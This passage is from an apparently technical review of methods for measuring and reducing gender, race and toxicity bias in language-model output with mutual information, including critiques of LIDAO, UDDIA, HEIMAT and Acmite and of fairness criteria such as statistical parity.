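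On that interpretation, 15.4% means 27 of the 175 gender pairs. Some pairs will differ by chance because the program draws words at random, and the number that can differ depends on how common toxicity is. At an overall toxicity rate of 10%, at most 20% of pairs can differ, and 18% would if the two results in each pair were unrelated. For the original model, at 71.4%, the figure for unrelated results would be 41%. The fall from 20.6% to 15.4% is therefore weak evidence that the model treats men and women more equally. The rise to 30.9% with the gender loss alone is equally weak evidence of harm, because toxicity also fell from 71.4% to 40.0%, which allows more pairs to differ. The smaller difference in regard is better evidence of less gender bias.

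The method is supposed to minimise mutual information, but the paper doesn't report it. The published rates for the two dialects are enough to calculate the mutual information between the dialect and whether a prompt led to toxic text. With both losses, the rates of toxic text fell to 10.2% for standard English and 23.9% for African American English. The gap grew from 10.4 to 13.7 points, and the mutual information rose from 0.012 to 0.025 bits. The method made toxic text much rarer for both dialects, but whether a prompt led to toxic text depended more on the dialect than before.

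The published figures don't allow the same calculation for gender. Even if the reported gap were a true difference between men and women, a smaller gap wouldn't necessarily mean less mutual information. Under that assumption, the toxicity probabilities would be 82% and 61% for the original model and 18% and 2% with both losses, so the gap would narrow while the mutual information rose from 0.038 to 0.053 bits.

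### Is the conflict unavoidable?

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) similarly found that reducing one kind of social bias often increased others or made the model less coherent. The paper tested four methods, including removing a bias direction from the internal states, editing some of the weights and instructing the model to avoid stereotypes, on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It targeted one kind of bias at a time and measured the effect on stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. The religion test had only 78 examples, however, so sampling error alone could change its score by several points.

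*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* reports the opposite pattern.

The 2026 paper tests a debiasing method on BERT and two related models. Reducing gender and race bias also improved scores for other categories, including nationality, religion and physical appearance. These models fill in missing words instead of writing whole texts, so the result may not hold for text generation.

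The most direct evidence on toxicity and bias comes from experiments on training data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small language models trained on a collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their general performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the extra reduction in bias came from removing toxic text rather than from having less text. When another model rewrote the toxic sentences in harmless language, bias fell only a little, possibly because the rewriting introduced other biases.

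This is consistent with the earlier finding that detoxification harms text by and about minorities, because the two results concern different methods and measures. A model can repeat fewer stereotypes while becoming worse at continuing a sentence in African American English, so a test of a joint method has to measure both.

Researchers still often treat reducing toxicity and reducing gender bias as separate tasks. *BiasFilter* (2025) introduces a method that reduces social bias during generation and works with commercial models whose weights are secret. Its dataset doesn't cover toxicity, but its developers plan to build a larger one that covers both toxicity and social bias.

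## Is every dependence on gender a bias, and is independence enough?

UDDIA's loss penalises "he" after "the man", although "he" is the right word there. Any method that tries to remove all information about gender from a text will make similar mistakes. Researchers therefore have to decide which kinds of dependence to remove, and whether a model without them would be fair.

### Two targets

The strict target is I(x; a) = 0, which means the text contains no information about the group. The narrow target is I(g; a) = 0, which means a chosen property g of the text, such as sentiment, is independent of the group. A model that meets the strict target also meets the narrow one for every g.

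Suppose a model describes the person in the prompt with "She is brilliant", "She is dull", "He is brilliant" or "He is dull". It always picks the right pronoun and uses each adjective half the time. The text reveals the gender with certainty, so I(x; a) is 1 bit. But half the sentences about each gender are positive, so I(g; a) is zero. To meet the strict target, the model would have to avoid gendered pronouns or choose them at random, and neither would make it fairer.

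The narrow target can miss biases that g does not measure. "She is a brilliant cook" and "He is a brilliant engineer" are equally positive, so a sentiment test misses the stereotype. Testing more properties one at a time helps, but it can still miss a bias that appears only in combinations of properties, as in the earlier example with "good cook" and "bad driver".

A compromise is to delete the words that can legitimately reveal the group, such as pronouns, and require the rest of the text to be independent of the group. Ghosal and colleagues came close to measuring this when they removed identity terms before training their classifier. Keeping the pronouns and measuring what the other words add doesn't work, because once a pronoun has revealed the gender, the other words add zero bits, however stereotyped they are.

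Targeting only a specific bias can still make the rest of the text worse. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examines whether a model can lose a bias and still recognise demographic groups. The method switches off internal features that strongly affect the model's demographic predictions. For the association between names and race, this reduced bias by 34.2% and raised perplexity by only 3.4%. For gender and professions, it reduced bias by 6.1% and raised perplexity by 70.5%, probably because the model also uses those features for other purposes.

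### When the answer should depend on the group

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. Advice on cancer screening should mention cervical cancer to most women and prostate cancer to most men. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. Suppose equal numbers of men and women state their gender and ask whether the draft applies to them. A model that always answers correctly has a mutual information of 1 bit between answer and gender, while a model with zero mutual information is wrong half the time.

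Real systems have made mistakes of this kind. Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Claude gave the answer that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Most bias tests wouldn't catch such errors. Of the 37 earlier benchmarks that Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed, 32 count any difference between groups as a fault, so a model whose output didn't depend on the group at all could get a perfect score.

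They built eight new benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Two scores summarise the results:

- Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly.
- Contextual awareness is A / (A + D), where A is the number of correct distinctions and D is the number of distinctions the model makes in the second half, where it should make none.

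A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes between them, and always picks the right group in the first half, scores 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on the older tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness on nearly every benchmark. For instance, one model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to be unbiased, it answered that neither gender was.

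Half of the benchmarks concern values rather than facts, such as which groups deserve extra effort in recruitment, and people can reasonably reject the answers counted as correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging the benchmarks. They also point out that a prompt such as "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the continuation should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the earlier benchmarks are of this type. We can use mutual information to measure how much the model's answers to such prompts depend on gender, but not to decide how much they should depend on it.

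### LIDAO's theorem

Liu and colleagues designed LIDAO to meet the narrow target I(g; a) = 0, where a is the group that the text mentions. The easiest way to reach this target is to keep g or a constant, by making every text positive or never mentioning a gender. Liu and colleagues argue that most earlier methods push models towards one of these extremes, which makes the text more unnatural than necessary.

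Their alternative rests on a theorem. Let sₜ be the first t tokens of the text. Suppose that for each token, at least one of these conditions holds:

I(g; xₜ | sₜ₋₁) = 0  or  I(a; xₜ | sₜ₋₁) = 0

Then I(g; a) = 0, which means that a token may add information about sentiment or gender, but not both.

The proof works backwards from the last token:

1. The complete text determines both g and a, so no uncertainty about either remains, and I(g; a | sₙ) = 0.
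2. Now suppose that I(g; a | sₜ) = 0 for some t, and that token t adds nothing about a. By the chain rule, I(a; g, xₜ | sₜ₋₁) = I(a; xₜ | sₜ₋₁) + I(a; g | sₜ) = 0 + 0.
3. Leaving out xₜ can't increase the information, so I(a; g | sₜ₋₁) = 0. If token t adds nothing about g instead, the same argument works with g and a exchanged.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 for each earlier token leads back to the empty text, where the result is I(g; a) = 0.

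Liu and colleagues require the condition only from the second token onwards, which isn't enough. If a model's entire output is always one word, either "gentleman" or "witch", there is no second token to check, but the word reveals both gender and sentiment. The first token must therefore be fixed or meet the condition too.

They also argue incorrectly in their proof that the information between g and a stays the same from one token to the next. A token that reveals nothing about a can still reveal how a is related to g, as in the earlier XOR example. The theorem is still correct, because under its condition another token cannot lower the information between g and a. Since this information is zero at the end, it must have been zero from the start.

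The four sentences about brilliant and dull people meet the condition. Half of the sentences with each pronoun are positive, so the pronoun doesn't help predict the sentiment. The adjective determines the sentiment but adds no information about gender beyond what the pronoun already gives. The model can therefore still use gendered pronouns.

However, the theorem doesn't make bias much easier to detect. The pronoun carries no information about sentiment only if texts that begin with "She" are as positive as texts that begin with "He", which is almost the same as the original goal. The condition is also stricter than necessary. A model that wrote "hero", "heroine", "villain" and "villainess" equally often would violate it, since each word indicates both gender and sentiment, but gender and sentiment would still be independent.

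### From the theorem to a loss

Call the two quantities in the condition ℓ_g and ℓ_a. At each token, LIDAO needs only one of them to be zero, so it minimises either

min(ℓ_g, ℓ_a)  or  ℓ_g × ℓ_a

The minimum version works on whichever loss is already smaller and ignores the other. The product version changes both, but unequally. Its gradient is

ℓ_a ∇ℓ_g + ℓ_g ∇ℓ_a

so each loss's gradient is weighted by the size of the other loss. If ℓ_g is 0.1 and ℓ_a is 0.4, the gradient of ℓ_g gets four times the weight. This drives the smaller loss towards zero and leaves the larger one mostly alone.

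Liu and colleagues approximate ℓ_g with PPLM's classifier loss and ℓ_a with UDDIA's gender loss. Because the two losses are on different scales, the minimum version might choose the same one at every token. To prevent this, the program divides each loss by a weighted average of its recent values, in which each token counts half as much as the one after it. If the sentiment loss has recently averaged 2 and is now 1, its scaled value is 0.5. If the gender loss has averaged 0.1 and is now 0.09, its scaled value is 0.9. The program therefore reduces the sentiment loss, which has the smaller scaled value, although its unscaled value is much larger.

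The program then adjusts the model's bias terms by one step, as UDDIA does, and combines the adjusted and original probabilities before drawing a token.

The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this algorithm, because both approximations use only the text so far, while the condition depends on how the text will end. Suppose a model always writes "dull" after "She is" and "brilliant" after "He is". The pronoun then predicts the sentiment perfectly, but a classifier given only "She is" detects nothing negative. Liu and colleagues attribute the bias that remains after LIDAO to inexact approximations.

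### When only the prompt names the group

LIDAO minimises I(g(x); a(x)), which misses bias when only the prompt names the group. The earlier bound for such cases follows from the chain rule:

I(g(x); a(c, x)) ≤ I(g(x); a(x)) + I(g(x); a(c, x) | a(x)) ≤ I(g(x); a(x)) + H(a(c, x) | a(x))

The last step uses the fact that the information about a variable can't exceed its entropy.

Suppose there are two equally common groups. If no reply names its group, the entropy term is 1 bit and the bound guarantees nothing. If 90% of the replies about each group name it and the rest mention no one, the entropy term falls to 0.1 bits, but the bound still allows a gap of 37 percentage points. A direct argument gives a tighter limit in the second case. If sentiment is independent of the group the reply mentions, the two groups can differ only in the 10% of replies that mention no one, so the gap is at most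 10 points.

An extended version called eLIDAO reduces the entropy term by making the model name the group more often. It instructs the same model to mention the gender given in the prompt as often as possible, then uses the resulting probabilities for gendered words and LIDAO's probabilities for all other words. This deliberately makes the text reveal more about gender, so eLIDAO may increase I(x; a) to reduce I(g; a).

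### Results on GPT-2, OPT and Falcon

Liu and colleagues tested LIDAO on GPT-2 Large, OPT and Falcon-7B-Instruct, all now several years old. They used the 175 pairs of prompts from Yang and colleagues' joint test of UDDIA and generated continuations of up to 20 tokens. They classified each continuation as being about men or women by which gender's words appeared more often.

The table shows the gaps between texts about men and texts about women, multiplied by 100. For sentiment, the gap is the difference in average scores. For regard, it is the total variation distance between the two groups' shares of negative, neutral and positive texts. For toxicity, it is the difference between the two groups' highest scores.

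| Model | Property | Original | UDDIA | LIDAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sentiment | 4.41 | 2.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 | Regard | 3.89 | 2.66 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2 | Toxicity | 9.35 | 11.74 | 9.88 |
| OPT | Sentiment | 0.98 | 5.40 | 0.03 |
| OPT | Regard | 11.58 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| OPT | Toxicity | 0.78 | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Falcon | Sentiment | 6.39 | 4.54 | 2.96 |
| Falcon | Regard | 2.83 | 2.56 | 2.59 |
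| Falcon | Toxicity | 12.64 | 14.94 | 10.16 |

LIDAO narrowed every gap except the toxicity gap for GPT-2, while UDDIA widened four of the nine gaps. LIDAO's text was usually more fluent than UDDIA's, though less fluent than the original model's. In the sentiment test on OPT, for example, perplexity rose from 23.62 to 40.16 with LIDAO and to 62.78 with UDDIA. The difference was smaller when two annotators compared 210 pairs of texts for fluency and friendliness. The published shares work out to 62 preferences for LIDAO, 56 for UDDIA and 92 ties.

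The results are less certain than they appear in the table. GPT-2 generated 3,500 continuations, and their sentiment scores had a standard deviation of 0.44. Even if every text had mentioned a gender, each sentiment gap would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the fall from 4.41 to 0.32 is suggestive but not conclusive. A toxicity gap can depend on a single extreme text in each group, so the rise in GPT-2's toxicity gap from 9.35 to 9.88 is weak evidence of harm.

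Liu and colleagues also chose the version of the loss that did better on each model. On GPT-2 they reported the minimum version. The product version left a sentiment gap of 2.96 and widened the regard gap to 4.35. They didn't report I(g; a), which LIDAO is supposed to reduce.

LIDAO did much worse when gender was determined from the prompt and the continuation together. It widened six of the nine gaps, including OPT's regard gap, which rose from 4.53 to 9.09. The extended version, eLIDAO, had smaller gaps than LIDAO in all nine cases, but three were still larger than the original model's. The older methods DExperts and PPLM reduced GPT-2's toxicity gap from 16.84 to 1.00 and 1.22, respectively, while eLIDAO reduced it to 5.91.

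### What a score of zero leaves out

Even if a method achieved I(g; a) = 0 for every property of interest, the model could still treat people badly, because mutual information measures only whether the groups differ.

Mutual information doesn't show which gender a model's texts favour. If 60% of the texts about men and 40% of the texts about women are positive, the mutual information is 0.029 bits, and it is the same if the percentages are reversed. For sentiment or toxicity, reporting each group's rate next to the score shows which group is worse off. For a topic such as family life, readers must also judge whether mentioning the topic does any harm.

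A model can also score zero while producing toxic text about every group. Suppose 2% of its texts about one group are toxic, and 10% of its texts about another. If the two groups are equally represented, the mutual information between group and toxicity is 0.022 bits. A developer could bring it to zero by reducing the higher rate to 2% or by raising the lower rate to 10%. Both changes give the same score, although the second helps nobody. An audit therefore needs the overall rate of toxicity as well as the difference between groups.

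*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) raises further objections to demographic parity in decisions about people. An organisation that doesn't understand a group's culture might select the same share of that group as of everyone else but pick the wrong people. A malicious organisation might select unqualified members of the group so that their failure seems to justify discrimination later. Similarly, a model writing recommendation letters could praise equal shares of men and women but choose the strongest men and the weakest women. The mutual information between praise and gender would still be zero.

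### Equal quality for each group

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, propose comparing how well a model represents each group. Let P be a target distribution, such as real biographies, and Q the model's distribution. Pₐ and Qₐ are the parts of each that concern group a. Equalized generative treatment requires that for any two groups a and b,

|D(Pₐ ‖ Qₐ) − D(P_b ‖ Q_b)| ≤ δ

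where D is a divergence such as KL or Jensen–Shannon and δ is the largest difference that the developer accepts. Texts about men and women may differ as much as they do in the target, but the model must be about equally accurate for both.

Earlier fairness criteria for generative models mostly concern how often each group appears. Vérine and colleagues prove that a model can get those shares exactly right and still represent one group much worse than another. The reason is that when the shares match, the overall divergence is a weighted average of the groups' divergences:

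D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(a) D(Pₐ ‖ Qₐ)

With two groups of equal size, an overall KL divergence of 0.1 bits could come from 0.1 bits in each group, or from 0.2 bits in one and zero in the other.

One study measured the precision and recall of biographies written by small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, after matching the proportions of men and women to those in real Wikipedia biographies. Precision is the share of generated biographies that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real biographies that resemble generated ones. The gaps between men and women reached 25 percentage points for precision and 15 for recall. In most cases, precision was higher for women and recall was higher for men, so the generated biographies of women were more realistic but less varied.

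Vérine and colleagues tried to narrow these gaps by training the models to reduce the largest group divergence instead of the average. This min-max training modestly narrowed both gaps in all four language models. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the precision gap fell from 25.4 to 22.3 points and the recall gap from 15.1 to 12.9. On a combined measure of precision and recall, a simpler method did better than min-max training for two of the four models.

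The definition has the same weakness as parity, because a developer can satisfy it by making the model worse for the group it represents best. In Vérine and colleagues' experiments with pictures of faces, min-max training nearly closed the gap between groups, but recall for the better-represented group fell from 91.7% to 86.6%. They describe such gains as a redistribution of errors. Min-max training protects against making every group equally bad, because that would raise the largest divergence, which the training minimizes.

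Whether a model satisfies equalized generative treatment also depends on the target. If real biographies discuss women's marriages at length but not men's, a model that copies this pattern exactly satisfies the criterion with δ = 0.

### Who should appear in the text?

When the prompt names the group, mutual information compares the groups with each other, so it needs no target. But many prompts don't name one. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times each to create a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women.

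The mutual information I(g(x); a(x)) can't show whether the overall share of each gender is a problem. If every generated chief executive is a woman, gender never varies and the mutual information is zero. To judge the shares, we need a target t(a), like the target for toxic text in the earlier decomposition, and a penalty such as KL[p(a) ‖ t(a)]. The penalty depends heavily on the target. For a model whose chief executives are 77% women, it is 0.59 bits if the target is the 33.0% of US chief executives who are women, 0.23 bits if the target is the 49.8% of residents who are women, and 0.22 bits if the target is an even split.

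*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) leaves this choice to the user. It describes a method that steers an image generator towards a declared mix of skin tones and reports how closely the pictures match it, without arguing that any mix is correct. This makes the choice open to inspection. Zheng and colleagues argue that it isn't enough, because a distribution becomes a standard of fairness only if someone can defend it. They break the defence into four decisions:

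1. What the evaluation is for. Inventing a character for a story is a different task from simulating a workforce.
2. Whose representation counts, for example the residents of a country or the people who now hold a job.
3. How much weight each person or category gets.
4. Which data and categories turn the answer into numbers.

For invented characters, they use a country's residents as the default, with every resident weighted equally. They reject using the current holders of the job because that would treat the results of past barriers and discrimination as a standard. Someone who wants to simulate the actual workforce could still defend matching the current holders.

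They also have reservations about giving every category an equal share, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the categories. With four religious categories, Christians would get 25%. If Protestants and Catholics counted separately, there would be five categories, and the two Christian ones would together get 40%.

They applied their target to 51,840 texts about characters in six roles and 12 countries and regions. In the main test, they asked the models to give each character a race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without specifying which. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the characters and the residents averaged 0.51 to 0.61 bits, depending on the model. This is the average information that one of these attributes would give a reader about whether a person came from the model or the population, if both were equally likely. Random variation with only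 30 texts per prompt would account for about 0.03 bits.

Replacing the population target with a uniform one changed the divergence for a typical combination of place, role and attribute by about 0.3 bits, in either direction. The choice of target can therefore matter as much as many differences between models. The results apply only to prompts that ask for these attributes, since a model might not mention them otherwise.

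The second decision is the weak point in the argument. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the words "in the United States" don't by themselves make residents the right comparison, and that other choices may be equally defensible. A model could also match the right shares but describe every member of a group in the same stereotyped way, so a target for each group's share doesn't replace a test of I(g; a).

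### Parity as a minimum check

These objections show that independence doesn't guarantee fairness, but they don't make it useless. In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examines the arguments in *Fairness Through Awareness* and another influential paper, and concludes that the case against independence is "rather weak". He also argues that independence plays a role that other criteria don't.

One practical advantage of parity is that it doesn't require correct answers. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that reliable labels are often scarce. A bedtime story or an invented biography may have no correct answer at all. Without one, researchers can't compare error rates, but they can still check whether stories about girls are as positive as stories about boys.

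Whether a difference is wrong remains a moral question. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) separates three stages at which groups can come to differ before anyone makes a decision about them. People are born with some potential, their circumstances affect the abilities they develop, and tests and CVs measure those abilities imperfectly. The paper gives two counterexamples to the rule that parity should be required exactly when the measured differences come from injustice or faulty measurement, so even a complete account of where a difference came from doesn't always settle whether parity should be required.

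Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, suggests treating statistical criteria as evidence of fairness or bias instead of as definitions. This also helps with the well-known problem that several plausible criteria usually can't all hold at once, because criteria that would contradict each other as definitions can still serve as conflicting evidence. How much weight each one deserves depends on the task and on what people know about it.

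On this view, the same number of bits can be strong evidence of bias in one test and no evidence in another. If two prompts for a bedtime story differ only in "boy" and "girl", and the stories about girls are reliably more negative, the difference has no obvious innocent explanation. But a correct model should give men and women different answers about the military draft.

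## How can a model be trained so that its text depends less on an attribute?

UDDIA and LIDAO correct the model at every token, which made UDDIA's joint method 14 times slower than plain GPT-2. A developer can instead change the model's weights once, before anyone uses it.

If a model writes the same sentence about everyone, the mutual information between the attribute and its text is zero, so a penalty on mutual information isn't enough by itself. Most training methods also include a term that keeps the text fluent or close to the original. They differ less in this term than in which two variables they try to make independent, and often neither is the generated text.

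### Human sentences in place of generated ones

Wang and colleagues try to make the gender that a sentence mentions independent of the sentence's meaning, which they represent with GPT-2's internal states. They leave GPT-2 unchanged and train a small extra layer of about 307,000 weights on top of it. The penalty is CLUB, the upper bound on mutual information that compares real pairs with shuffled ones.

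Estimating this penalty requires sentences that mention one gender more than the other, which GPT-2 rarely generates. Wang and colleagues put the share at 6.75%, citing *BOLD*, but *BOLD* reports 6.57%. At either rate, a program has to generate about 15 sentences for each usable one, and it needs new sentences whenever training changes the model.

They avoid this with importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. The samples are sentences that people wrote, and a program can find the gendered ones by searching for words. Sentence i gets the weight

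wᵢ = lᵢ / (l₁ + … + l_N), where lᵢ = p_new(xᵢ) / p_GPT-2(xᵢ)

If training has made one sentence twice as likely and left the others unchanged, that sentence gets twice the weight of each of the others. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes an unknown constant, the ratio of the rates at which the two models write gendered sentences.

The method assumes that GPT-2's probabilities match the human text, which is only roughly true. The weights can also be very uneven, because each batch has only eight sentences. A sentence that becomes 6.7 times as likely, like the earlier twenty-token example, gets 49% of the total weight even if the other seven don't change. The weights hardly mattered in the experiments, where setting them all equal lowered the average fairness score from 0.837 to 0.824.

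Two more terms protect fluency:

L = L_fair + 2 L_LM + 2 L_gender

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, computed on human-written sentences that favour neither gender. L_gender is a distillation loss, which trains the model to copy another model's probabilities, in this case GPT-2's. It applies once the text has mentioned a gender, and it covers only gendered words, so that the model still predicts "her" after "She is known for". Copying GPT-2's probabilities for all words would also bring back its preference for "nurse" after "she".

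Without one of these terms, the model wrote phrases such as "The woman was known for his hard work". 19.4% of its sentences about women had a male word within seven words of the female one, compared with 8.9% for the full method. These figures also include harmless phrases such as "her husband". Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the distillation loss, but according to their formula, the term they switched off was L_LM.

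In the main test, the model completed prompts about 18 professions. The score is the number of texts about the less frequent gender divided by the number about the more frequent one, so a score of 1 means equal numbers.

| Prompts about | GPT-2 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 0.855 | 0.958 |
| Science and technology | 0.154 | 0.785 |
| Industry and manufacturing | 0.418 | 0.821 |
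| Entertainment and arts | 0.369 | 0.784 |

These ratios put bounds on how much the mentioned gender depends on the type of job, but they don't show how the model describes men and women. If the four categories are weighted equally, the mutual information between category and gender was at least 0.049 bits for GPT-2 and at most 0.007 bits after training, whichever gender was more frequent in each category. The dependence therefore fell, although opposite imbalances between jobs in the same category could still cancel out.

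The mutual information penalty may not have been necessary. An older method, which trained GPT-2 on texts with the genders swapped and on predictions averaged across genders, had an average score of 0.805, close to the 0.837 of Wang and colleagues' method. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 29.37 for the original GPT-2 to 32.44 with the older method and 31.39 with Wang and colleagues' method.

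Wang and colleagues also measured local bias as the KL divergence between the next-token distributions after prompts such as "She works as" and "He works as". By the identity for reference distributions, the mutual information between the gender and the next token is at most half of this divergence. Settings with lower perplexity generally had a larger divergence, so a developer has to choose how much fluency to give up to reduce the divergence.

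### Tables with computable probabilities

Language models can also generate tables, by writing each row as text such as "age is 20". The mutual information between columns is then much easier to compute than for ordinary prose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, divide the columns into protected ones, such as gender and race, advantages such as income and education, and everything else. With a for all the protected columns and y for all the advantages, they minimise

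I(y; a) + β · KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

where β sets how closely the new table must resemble the old one. By the data processing inequality, I(y; a) is at least as large as the information between any single advantage and any combination of protected columns. It therefore covers the XOR cases that UDDIA's sum of separate losses can miss.

The model can generate the columns in any order, so it can compute both p(y | a) and p(y). Averaging log₂ [p(y | a) / p(y)] over generated rows estimates the mutual information without a classifier. This assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent across column orders, which training doesn't guarantee.

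One version of the method changes the weights by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely. Each row's score is the negative of its log-ratio. Suppose the table has equal numbers of men and women, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes. A high-earning man then scores −0.58 and a high-earning woman scores +1, so training favours rows like hers. The program generates new rows after each round, and the scores approach zero as men's and women's incomes become more equal. The printed algorithm omits the minus sign and would widen the gap if run as printed, but the results suggest that the program used the correct sign.

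The other version keeps the weights fixed and changes only the step that generates the advantages. It replaces p(y | a) with

λ p(y) + (1 − λ) p(y | a)

and trains a small network to choose λ for each group. In the earlier example with three job words, λ = ½ would reduce the mutual information from 0.117 to 0.028 bits.

Li and colleagues tested both versions by training a classifier on generated census tables to predict who has a high income. The table shows the results for gender and income.

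| Table generator | Published mutual information | Gap in predictions (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.01 | 17.3 | 84.3% |
| New weights, β = 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 76.4% |
| New weights, β = 1 | 1.20 | 9.0 | 81.7% |
| Mixing, β = 0.1 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 82.1% |

The paper doesn't give a unit for the mutual information, but hundredths of a nat would fit, because the value for the real table would then be 0.036 bits, almost the same as the 0.037 calculated earlier from census data. If that is the unit, new weights with β = 0.1 reduced the mutual information from 0.10 to 0.004 bits, and mixing reduced it to 0.0003 bits.

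Those last values are too low to describe the classifier's predictions, because a gap of 6 points requires at least 0.002 bits if two thirds of the people are men. The published values therefore probably describe the generated rows, although the paper's definition refers to predictions. If so, the mixing result shows that a classifier can favour one gender even when income is almost independent of gender in the generated table it was trained on. The classifier could use other columns, such as hours worked, that are related to both income and gender. The guarantee from the data processing inequality covers the columns in y, but not predictions from the remaining columns.

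Shrinking the gap to 1.4 points, the smallest achieved, also made the classifier much less accurate. It was barely more accurate than a program that always predicted a low income, which would be right about 76% of the time and have no gap, because only about 24% of people in such census data have high incomes. The classifier still ranked people by likely income fairly well.

The main advantage of the new weights over older methods appeared when the researchers tested race and education instead of gender and income. Three older generators, designed to remove the link between gender and income, left gaps of 8 to 23 points between races in predicted education. The gap was 7.1 points for the original model and 2.0 for the new weights with β = 0.1.

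### Prompts that differ in one word

For ordinary text, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* applies the definition of mutual information most directly. Its method, HEIMAT, first has the model complete 20,000 prompts about a person's gender or race and keeps the five likeliest words for each. The model then suggests related words, including synonyms and opposites. A program puts these words into otherwise identical sentences and trains the model to predict the same next token after each (or the same missing word, for BERT). With n versions of a sentence, the loss is

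L = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ average of all n distributions)

This equals the mutual information between the inserted word and the next token when the n words are equally likely. Computing it requires no classifier, and the average in the formula is the true mixture.

However, the loss covers only one token, and it penalises every difference, including reasonable ones. The paper's example is that Christians are more likely than followers of other religions to be in a church. The loss also does nothing to preserve fluency. The average score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell only slightly, from 79.24 to 79.09 for BERT and from 52.31 to 52.00 for Llama-2, but those tasks don't test how well a model writes.

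Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a version about another group. StereoSet similarly compares stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The ideal score on both is 50. The training lowered Llama-2's gender score from 60.30 to 54.07 on CrowS-Pairs and from 70.60 to 55.45 on StereoSet. The paper doesn't report the divergence that the training minimised.

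It does include a plot of the pronouns that ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, predicts after sentences about a nurse and a doctor. Before training, "she" was much more likely for the nurse and "he" for the doctor, and training narrowed both differences. This is direct evidence of less dependence, but only for one sentence. In a published example, Llama-2 generated text before training in which a police officer kills a Black man. In the text it generated after training, the man ends up in a coma following an accident. A measure of how negative the text is might hardly change between the two.

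### A stereotype in the prompt

In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add a stereotype to the prompt, such as that women lack technical competence, and try to make the response independent of it. If x is the response, b the stereotype and c the original task, they aim to minimize I(x; b | c).

They collected 3,953 stereotypes from two datasets and had another language model write a fair counterpart for each, for example that women can have technical expertise. The model being trained wrote a response to each task, and the other language model removed any unsupported assumptions about gender. Training then compares three sets of next-token probabilities along this fixed response:

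- p⁰, given only the task
- pˢ, given the task and a stereotype
- pᶠ, given the task and the fair counterpart

From these, they calculate three losses:

L_anchor = average of −log p⁰(correct token)

L_MI = average of KL(pˢ ‖ p⁰)

L_dir = average of KL(pˢ ‖ pᶠ)

The averages run over the tokens of the response and, for the last two losses, over three relevant stereotypes. L_anchor trains the model to write the cleaned response, L_MI trains it to ignore the stereotype, and L_dir trains it to treat the stereotype like its fair counterpart. The total is L_anchor + λ L_MI + L_dir, where λ is 1 for three passes through the data and 3 for the last one (2 for Qwen3). Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The finished system switches the adapter on when a prompt is similar enough to a known stereotype.

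L_MI differs from the mutual information in two ways. First, it uses p⁰ in place of the mixture, which is the average output over all the stereotypes that could be in the prompt. By the identity for reference distributions, this adds the KL divergence from the mixture to p⁰. Suppose a model writes "nurse" 50% of the time without a stereotype and 60% of the time with one, whichever stereotype the prompt contains. The response then reveals nothing about which stereotype was in the prompt, so the mutual information is zero, but the penalty is 0.029 bits. This extra penalty is useful for removing stereotypes.

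The fixed response is a more serious problem. Computing the KL divergence between two distributions over texts requires averaging over texts that the model would write with the stereotype in the prompt, as Amini and colleagues' estimator does. Lan and colleagues instead use a fixed response without gender assumptions, so they miss the responses where a stereotype might have the most effect. Suppose 10% of a model's responses start with "She" and the rest with "They", whether or not the prompt contains a stereotype. After "They" the stereotype changes nothing, but after "She" it raises the probability of "nurse" from 10% to 90%. The true divergence is 0.25 bits, but the penalty is zero for a response that starts with "They", so L_MI is not an upper bound on the mutual information.

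Even a perfect estimate would measure how much the text depends on stated stereotypes, not on gender. If the added statements had no effect on a model's output, but it still wrote "nurse" for women and "doctor" for men, then pˢ, pᶠ and p⁰ would be the same, and L_MI and L_dir would be zero. Only L_anchor, which uses the cleaned responses, would train this model towards treating men and women alike.

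The table shows the scores before and after training. BBQ tests whether a model answers questions with a stereotype. Its column covers questions that don't give enough information for an answer, and the ideal score is zero. The last column is the average accuracy on science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | BBQ | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
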